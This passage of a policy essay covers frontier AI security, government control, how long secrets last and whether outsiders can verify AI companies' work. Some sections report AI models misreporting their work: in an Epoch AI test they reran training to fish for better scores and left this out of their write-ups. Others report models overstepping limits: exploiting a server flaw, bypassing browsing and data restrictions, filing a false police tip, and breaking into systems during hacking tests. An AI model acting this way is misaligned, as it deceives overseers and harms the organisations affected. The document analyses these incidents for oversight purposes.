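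The most drastic proposal is a government programme. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that private companies cannot safely build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that the state will inevitably step in. In a 2024 summary on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's website, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

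President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. That Department of Energy programme applies AI to scientific research and works with private companies, but it does not take over their frontier models.

Not all of Aschenbrenner's arguments support a government programme. Competition between companies is a reason to hold them all to the same rule, which the government could do while leaving the research in private hands. The government's power to vet people is a reason for it to help screen employees, as it already does for defence contractors. Justifying a state programme also requires arguing that companies would still be unsafe with that help.

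### RAND's five security levels

The debate about guarding weights mostly uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker and includes the protections of the levels before it. The sums below are the most each attacker would spend on one operation.

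| Level | Attackers | Size of one operation | Some of the added protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few ways to reach the weights, a programme against insider threats |
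| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, protection against simple radio eavesdropping |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Complete isolation from outside networks, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, but at SL5, the highest level, it says only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies.

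The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights: some said no more than a few dozen, and others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or unworkable.

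The limit on output shows how such measures work and what they cost. Weights are large. Those of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro take up about 1.4 terabytes even in a compact form. Suppose that the hardware lets only 10 kilobytes a second leave the room. A thief who had complete control of the computers inside would then need

$$\frac{1.4\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{4}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 1.4\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

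or more than four years, to send the weights out. The same limit allows well over a thousand words of text a second, which is plenty for a group of researchers but hopeless for a service with millions of customers. RAND's experts accordingly disagreed about whether such limits were practical.

The limit does not protect methods. A 2,000-word description of a new training technique would get through in little more than a second, and an employee could just remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have therefore drawn up a separate five-level scale for methods. The 20 experts they consulted were most worried about people, including employees who reveal something by accident in conversation. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communications. So keeping methods secret will probably disrupt daily work more than guarding weights does.

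### What SL5 would require of a building and its staff

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a company would have to do to reach SL5. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to do so by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, especially those involving buildings and hardware.

The computers would have no connection to outside networks. They would stand in what the draft calls Red Zones, whose walls, floors and ceilings form an unbroken barrier. Windows would be allowed only where a safety code required them, and they could not open. People would enter through two interlocking doors, so that nobody could follow a colleague in. Wireless devices would be banned. If the company left sensitive material outside locked containers, guards would have to respond to an alarm within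 five minutes.

The weights would be kept in a still more restricted part of the network, which would run only code that staff had tested and signed in advance, so researchers could not try out programs there. Large data transfers between sites would have to use encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

The company would sort its staff into five grades by how much they could access. Only people in the highest grade could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. To reach that grade, an employee would go through interviews and reference checks, then accept intensive monitoring and some restrictions after leaving the job.

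The radio shielding in a Red Zone serves the same purpose as the copper lining that ARPA reportedly wanted for the ILLIAC IV's room at Illinois. But the lining would not have stopped a dishonest employee or an intruder on the ARPANET, whereas SL5 is meant to stop both kinds of threat. ARPA would also have needed shielding to protect secret data and results, while an AI company needs it mainly to protect model weights.

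Much of the draft comes from the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but it replaces government clearances with the company's own grades and lets the company's chief security officer approve the site. A company could therefore work under conditions much like those at an intelligence agency without any of its research being classified. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting would be enough or the government would have to screen the staff.

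### Government policy in 2026

The US government has begun working more closely with AI companies in 2026, but it has not taken over their research. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It created a voluntary review of models before release, with secret benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. The White House withdrew that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold US companies back against China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

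Secret benchmarks create another problem. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers will have little chance to challenge a decision that the order covers their model, because the record is classified. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points to a better approach. For decades the government has published the thresholds at which export rules apply, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could do the same for AI, so that companies would know in advance whether the order covered them.

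In August the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) warned that some foreign governments exploit open research. Its remedies include automated vetting of research proposals, more help from counter-intelligence and a ban on fundamental research funding for Chinese military companies. It also promises cybersecurity guidelines for research institutions, but gives few details of them, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). It also proposes to "roll back over-classification", on the grounds that it keeps useful people out of national security work.

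On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that coordinates federal policy and consults companies, consumers and religious groups, among others, rather than the research programme its name suggests. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. A week earlier, Trump had said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves. The government is still some way from the project that Aschenbrenner predicted.

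### What US law lets the government keep secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classification. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons, intelligence or science related to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. The order forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, or to classify basic research that has no clear connection with national security.

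Under the Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if no official has classified it and regardless of who paid for the work. In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the act can lawfully silence people who never had access to government secrets.

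Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency tells the Patent Office that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. It can apply to an invention made entirely with private money, in which case the inventor may ask for compensation. The law covered Slotnick's 1962 application for his patent on parallel processors. Thousands of secrecy orders are in force, but they apply only to inventors who seek a patent.

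Export controls limit who may receive certain technology. Sending a controlled design abroad can require a licence, and so can showing it to a foreign colleague in the United States. The main regulations do not apply to published technology, or to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A company may therefore need a licence to share a secret technology with a foreign partner, but it usually doesn't need one to publish that technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most capable closed models under export control but exempted open weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

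National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, protects fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared. The National Academies quote its main rule, that these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that "classification is the only appropriate mechanism" when national security requires control. An agency should therefore either classify the research or leave it unrestricted. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Defense Department restated this policy in 2008 and 2010.

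The directive is still in force, but the government has added other rules. The National Academies think that "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but is still restricted by agencies, has made the line between open and restricted research less clear. Congress's defence act for 2025 also bars Defense Department money for universities that carry out fundamental research with certain listed foreign organisations, according to the Association of American Universities. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* distinguishes such rules from classification and export control because they mostly concern researchers' foreign ties rather than the content of their work.

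### Whether a private training method could be classified

Suppose an AI company uses its investors' money and its own computers to invent a much more efficient way to train models. None of the staff has used classified information. Officials believe the method would help China build better weapons, and they want to keep it secret.

The government could not simply classify the method, because it does not own the method and did not pay for it. It does not control the method either, since the present order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. President Carter's 1978 classification order said more explicitly that officials could not classify the product of private research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the product revealed classified information that the developer had received. The present order lacks that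 sentence, but its conditions lead to much the same result.

The other laws would not help the officials much either. A general training method is not nuclear weapons information, although a model's answer could be if it contained a warhead design. The government can impose a secrecy order only if the company applies for a patent, and the company can keep the method as a trade secret instead. The government could add the method to the export control list to stop the company from sharing it privately with foreigners, but under the present rules the company could still publish it.

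The company could not rely on the openness promised to universities in NSDD-189 to protect its method, because the directive's definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research. That exclusion does not give the government any power to classify the method.

If the Defense Department pays the company to adapt the method for a weapon, however, officials can classify the adapted version because it is information produced for the government. The ILLIAC IV was in this position from the start because ARPA paid for it. Slotnick could bargain over what work the campus would accept, but he could not deny the government's power to classify what it had paid for.

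A voluntary review under the June order falls somewhere in between. The National Security Agency can classify its own test results because it produced them. Giving the government a description of a training method does not transfer ownership of the method, but the terms of the agreement could limit what the company may say afterwards. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) advises companies to control carefully what they share. A company could be free to publish its method but not the government's finding that the resulting model was dangerous.

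To restrict private methods in general, Congress would probably have to pass an AI law like the Atomic Energy Act, which would be hard to write. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and have few civilian uses, so lawmakers could describe the secret information fairly narrowly, but a better training method may improve a hacking tool, a medical model and a translation service. Courts are also very reluctant to let the government stop publication in advance, and a law covering ordinary computer science would be harder to defend than one covering hydrogen bombs.

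### Objections from people who take the threat seriously

The most serious objection to a government programme comes from people who also regard advanced AI as a matter of national security. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, contends that no great power would let a rival pursue sole control of superintelligence unopposed. It would spy on the project and sabotage it, at first with cyberattacks on training runs and in the extreme case with missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be hard to hide and would invite such an attack.

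Supporters of a government project can rightly reply that China would have the same reason to attack a private company that was about to build superintelligence. But a state programme makes the military purpose much harder to deny, so a rival government would have less reason to wait and see. Good security does not remove the danger either. SL5 should make cyberattacks harder, but it cannot protect a data centre from a missile. It may even make sabotage more likely, because a rival that can steal a copy of the model may feel little need to destroy it and may see no other option once it is locked out.

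Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage would not deter. Their objection is therefore a much stronger argument against a national race for superintelligence than against security rules for companies.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects to treating AI as a contest between nations. It argues that Aschenbrenner gives too little thought to a pause in development and is too pessimistic about international cooperation. The White House strategy lends this some support, since it accepts that mutual restraint can serve American interests and cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons, though it does not propose a similar ban for AI. Guarding weights is compatible with an international pause and may even be necessary for one, because a pause would achieve little if anyone could steal the most advanced model and continue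 developing it.

There is also the cost to research. Aschenbrenner says it is better to keep 90 percent of American progress than to have all of it stolen. That depends on how fast the rival would advance without stealing. Suppose that two countries start level, that security works perfectly, and that it slows American research to 0.9 of its usual pace. If the rival advances at a fraction $r$ of that usual pace, the American lead after $T$ months is

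$$(0.9-r)\,T.$$

The lead after two years is 9.6 months with $r = 0.5$ and 1.2 months with $r = 0.85$. If a rival needs two months to steal and use each new method, the US would have a two-month lead without extra security. In this example, extra security lengthens the lead only if the rival's own pace is below about 82 percent of the American pace.

The measures could also slow research by more than 10 percent. US security clearances normally go only to citizens, and many AI researchers in the country are foreign. A government programme that required clearances would lose some of them, even though the White House strategy is to attract "top-tier global talent". A company using its own grades, as in the SL5 draft, could at least decide whom to trust.

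Some of RAND's experts doubted that any of this would stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Aschenbrenner replies that China was probably not yet making its greatest effort, so American companies only had to stay ahead of the effort it was making. This is a good reason to adopt the cheaper measures at once, since they stop criminals and ordinary spies whatever China does later. It is a weaker reason to pay for SL5, which is worth its cost only if China makes its greatest effort and the defences hold.

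## Whether secrecy keeps knowledge from rivals

A rival that cannot steal a method may still work it out independently, which security cannot prevent. The three positions on frontier AI differ first on how long this takes. People who want developers to publish usually assume that secrets do not last, so secrecy hinders science considerably and delays rivals very little. Some would still favor publication if secrets did last, because they value outside scrutiny more than delaying rivals.

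Companies that withhold dangerous work need secrecy to last only until defenders finish their repairs. Anthropic expected to have 6 to 12 months when it held back Mythos Preview. Supporters of government security rules need secrecy to last longer; Aschenbrenner, for example, wants a lead of a year or two. Their case also depends on rivals learning mainly through theft, because guards and locked rooms can't stop a competitor from having the same idea.

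### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that $n$ rival groups are working in the same field, that each would rediscover a secret method at a rate of $r$ times a year, and that the method leaks at a rate of $m$ times a year. In a short time $dt$, the chance that the secret gets out is $(nr+m)\,dt$. The chance that it is still safe after $t$ years is then $e^{-(nr+m)t}$, and its average life is

$$T=\frac{1}{nr+m}.$$

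If there is one rival, with a rediscovery rate of 0.25 a year, and there are no leaks, the secret lasts four years on average. If there are five rivals, each with a rediscovery rate of one third a year, and the leak rate is 0.2 a year, it lasts a little over six months on average. These rates are only illustrations, but changing the leak rate in each case shows how much longer security can make the secret last.

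| | No leaks | Leaks at 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One rival, rediscovery at 0.25 a year | 4 years | 2.2 years |
| Five rivals, rediscovery at one third a year each | 7.2 months | 6.4 months |

Stopping every leak adds 21 months in the first case and about three weeks in the second. So security helps a lot when few people could have found the method, but hardly at all when many are close to it. How long a secret lasts also varies widely around the average. Even in the four-year case, the secret has a 22 percent chance of being gone within the first year.

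The formula gives the time until the first rival has the method, but a government may care only about one particular rival. In the five-rival case without leaks, any given rival takes three years on average. The last of the five takes almost seven years if each finder keeps quiet, but all five have the method after about seven months if the first finder publishes. A secret therefore lasts much longer in a field where everyone is secretive.

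The model also wrongly treats the rivals as independent. Researchers in AI read the same papers, move between the same companies and use similar tools, so several groups may have an idea in the same month, or none of them may have it for years. The rate is not constant either, because a method can be almost impossible to find until some other discovery makes it easy. Even an announcement without details helps rivals, because they learn from it that the problem has a solution.

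METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

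If everyone in the field works twice as fast, a secret that would have lasted four years lasts only two. But the field makes as much progress in those two years as it used to make in four, so the shorter delay is worth about as much to the secret's owner. If only the owner speeds up, because it keeps its best research models for its own staff, the secret still lasts four years and is worth twice as much.

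### Public-key cryptography

Cryptography provides an unusually clear test of whether secrecy works, because the secret did not leak and the dates are known. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in a classified paper that in principle no shared key was needed. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, wrote up a second method a couple of months later.

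Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the principle in November 1976, with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the method now called RSA, which is very close to Cocks's. In both, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and announces the product $N$. In Cocks's version, the sender turns a message $M$ into

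$$M^{N} \bmod N,$$

the remainder after dividing $M^N$ by $N$. RSA uses a separately chosen exponent $e$ in place of the exponent $N$. Anyone can encrypt a message, but decrypting it is easy only for someone who knows $p$ and $q$.

GCHQ thus had Cocks's method to itself for about three years and five months, Williamson's for less than three years, and Ellis's idea for nearly seven. Its security was excellent, and it said nothing in public until December 1997, but academics still made the same discoveries independently.

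The GCHQ case supports the view that secrets don't last, though three to seven years is a long time in AI. Anthropic would have welcomed a three-year lead with Mythos Preview. The academics were also working openly. If Diffie and Hellman had worked for another government's secret agency, GCHQ might have gone on believing that it alone had made the discovery.

One case is weak evidence about the average. If Cocks's method is a single draw from the model, a delay of three years and five months is compatible with an average life of anywhere from 11 months to more than a century, by the usual 95 percent standard. Moreover, people know about this case because somebody rediscovered the secret. Methods that nobody has rediscovered are still secret, so they are missing from any list of examples.

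### How far open-weight models lag

For AI, the closest thing to a regular measurement is the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

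Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days only because time had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. Earlier flagship models that Raschka lists, including DeepSeek-R1, were between 71 and 130 days behind.

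Other estimates of the general gap are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, where an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrives at 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, and the length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is

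$$5.5\times\log_2 1.74\approx 4.4\ \text{months}.$$

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The lag is also longer in cybersecurity, where withholding matters most at present. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October 2026 was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is at the short end of what Anthropic had expected for Mythos Preview.

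All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

How long a rival lags in capability also doesn't show how long a method stayed secret. Moonshot might match a closed model by rediscovering its training method, by learning it from a former employee, by training on the closed model's answers, or by finding a different method that works as well. In the last case, the original method is still secret but no longer gives much of an advantage. A rival might also know the method and lag only because it has fewer chips.

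The gap between the closed companies may be better evidence, since a lack of chips is less likely to explain it. These companies do not publish their training methods, but in October 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, according to Mantell and Stewart, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Their secret methods had not given any of the three a lasting lead over the other two.

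The measured lags are long enough for companies that want to withhold a model for half a year while others repair their software, but shorter than the year or two that Aschenbrenner wants. He could answer that the lags were measured under poor security, and that a rival who could steal nothing would fall further behind. That may be true, but it depends on how much rivals rely on theft to catch up, which none of these estimates measures.

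### Two proofs on one day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of reducing a square table of numbers to a single number. Both multiply together one entry from each row and column, do this in every possible way, and add up the products, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. There are fast ways to compute the determinant. The two companies proved that for the permanent the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. On the blog Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls Anthropic's paper the year's most important result in the field, "for now".

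OpenAI's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 47-year-old hypothesis, appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's, according to 新智元's Chinese news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The Czech technology site Root.cz describes the proofs as independent in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). If they were, rediscovery by a rival looks very fast.

There is good evidence that OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's published paper. For a table with $n$ rows, Anthropic proved that the number of steps is at least

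$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})},$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of". OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is weaker, and someone copying would presumably have taken the stronger result. OpenAI's paper also came with about 440,000 lines of computer-checkable proof, compared with Anthropic's 73,000.

The methods are less clearly separate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought on a first reading that the techniques looked similar. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes a compression step in both proofs, followed by an old technique called diagonalisation. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the proofs share some ideas and differ at several key steps. The resemblance could arise because both companies' models learned from much the same mathematics, or because a hint passed between researchers.

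Such hints are plausible. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* on 27 November that many earlier rumours of mathematical breakthroughs at the AI companies had turned out to be correct. Aaronson also had specific information about a result in code-breaking theory that the companies had not yet released. Somebody may have shared it with permission rather than leaked it. But people outside the companies clearly learn that results exist before they are public, and a rival who hears that a problem has been solved has good reason to put more computers on it.

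The shared release date is weak evidence that the two companies found their proofs at about the same time. OpenAI could have finished its proof weeks earlier and published it when it saw Anthropic's. The companies probably found their proofs independently, but how far apart in time is unknown.

VP ≠ VNP was also a famous problem, and both companies knew what they were looking for. The owner of a secret training method has an advantage that neither company had here, because its rivals may not know there is anything to find.

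### Epoch AI's rediscovery test

In October 2026, Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models could rediscover a recent human invention (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The researchers took two models whose training data predated the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and cut them off from the internet. They gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

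Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, apparently by reusing older methods. Its version also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that used such models to hunt for a competitor's secret would need people to check every supposed discovery.

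Newer models then became available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score in the test with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the score reported in the paper.

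This is evidence both for and against the value of secrecy. Two of the best models of 2026, working alone, could not rediscover a method that people had recently invented, so AI has not yet made every secret easy to rediscover. Publication evidently helped, since the best result came from a model that could draw on the paper. But publication did not provide the whole benefit, because getting a published method to work also takes skill and time. A company that withholds a method therefore delays its rivals by less than $T$, because they would have needed some weeks or months to get it working even after publication.

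The comparison between old and new models doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because GPT-6 Astra was also a more capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its advantage may have come from that. Two failures are also weak evidence, since both models would have failed a quarter of the time even if each had an even chance of success. And a real rival would have far more than 3,000 hours of GPU time, and experienced researchers to direct the models.

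AI agents did much better on a different task. Anthropic had agents look for training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in a model. Their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. How fast AI can rediscover a method therefore probably depends a good deal on the kind of method, and a single value of $r$ for all AI research would be misleading.

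### Measurements that would settle it

Epoch AI's test could be extended to measure the effect of publication properly. Researchers would take perhaps thirty recent methods and, for each one, give the same model three starting points: no information, only the news that a better method exists, and the full paper. Comparing the first two would show how much an announcement alone helps, and comparing the last two would show how much the details add. Running the test with human teams using AI would be better still, but expensive.

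Google DeepMind may already have the data for a more realistic measurement, because it reportedly holds back "strategic" papers for six months. Someone at the company could count how many of those papers were overtaken by outside work during the wait. The model predicts about 12 percent with one rival at 0.25 a year and no leaks, and about 61 percent with five rivals and leaks, as in the second case. Out of twenty papers, that is about two versus twelve, so even a rough count would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

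A high count would be strong evidence that withholding methods achieves little, but a low count would be harder to interpret, since competitors might have found the same methods and kept quiet. Each company could address this by publishing a digital fingerprint of every important method on the day it finds it. A fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the contents but lets the company prove later that the document existed on that date. Once the methods became public, anyone could compare the dates and see how long each company had been the only one to have a given method.

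## Whether outsiders can check work that is not published

Secrecy shuts out people who want to check the work, even if it delays rivals by only a few months. Slotnick's open-publication rule would have let suspicious people on campus read what the ILLIAC IV had been computing. When an AI company keeps its methods and some of its models private, the public has to rely instead on the company's own reports, legally required disclosures, testers who work under confidentiality, and tests that outsiders run on released models.

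### What companies report about themselves

AI companies usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the tests they ran on it. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders could not write most of either document, because only the company sees how a model behaves in training and when its own staff use it.

Readers mostly have to take AI developers' published figures on trust. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected wrong test results in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May (Anthropic, 2025). Someone with only the card could hardly have noticed the mistake. A later risk report also corrected its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The risk report also disclosed that some contractors had obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used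 them, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but it learned of the problem from an outside tip.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as the sources of its training data or the computing power it used. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The researchers changed many of the questions and some of the companies between editions, so the size of the latest fall is uncertain. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, though IBM does not make the most capable models and has fewer secrets to lose. The index also counts only whether a company gives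 an answer, without testing whether the answer is true.

### The incidents of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites in ways it had not intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

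Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and had seen someone "matching the description". Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

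ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, and for 72 of them Anthropic did not know what its model had done, so it could not have reported the incident however honest it was.

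Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Before Anthropic's account came out, the Philadelphia police had already identified themselves in a public statement, which CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Without that statement, the public would have been much less likely to hear the police's side.

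More serious incidents that summer raise the same doubt about whether a company can find its own failures. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. It had started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January, which staff came across while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator.

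Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but less than it sounds. If the search catches each incident with probability $p$, independently of the rest, it catches all four with probability $p^4$. For $p = 0.5$ that is

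$$0.5^4 \approx 0.06,$$

so a search that misses half of all incidents would still pass this check about one time in sixteen. The four were also incidents that earlier searches had already found, which probably makes them easier than average to find.

Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic for the logs but did not get them. Anthropic assured him that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the break-ins. In his reply of 2 September, Casar (2026) called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs. He was right that outsiders could not check it, even if it is true. Attackers might learn from full logs how to repeat the break-ins, but that risk does not justify withholding them from everyone, because Anthropic could edit them before publication or show them to Congress in private.

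### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments that says how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

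California developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The public cannot read these documents, but the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

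New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to prepare technical documentation that its AI Office can demand. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the office. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. However, officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

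None of these laws would have helped the Philadelphia police much. California counts an incident as critical only in cases such as death, injury or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder does not qualify. Even if it had, the report would have gone to the state rather than to the police, and Anthropic's nine days between discovery and notification were within California's limit. New York's limit would have saved six days, but neither limit would have covered the 72 days before the discovery.

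The laws are more useful against deliberate concealment, since a company that hides a serious incident now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. They also let officials learn about internal models that customers never see. But none of them requires a company to publish its training methods. The training data summary that the EU requires comes closest, and it is far too general for anyone to repeat the training.

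### Testing under confidentiality

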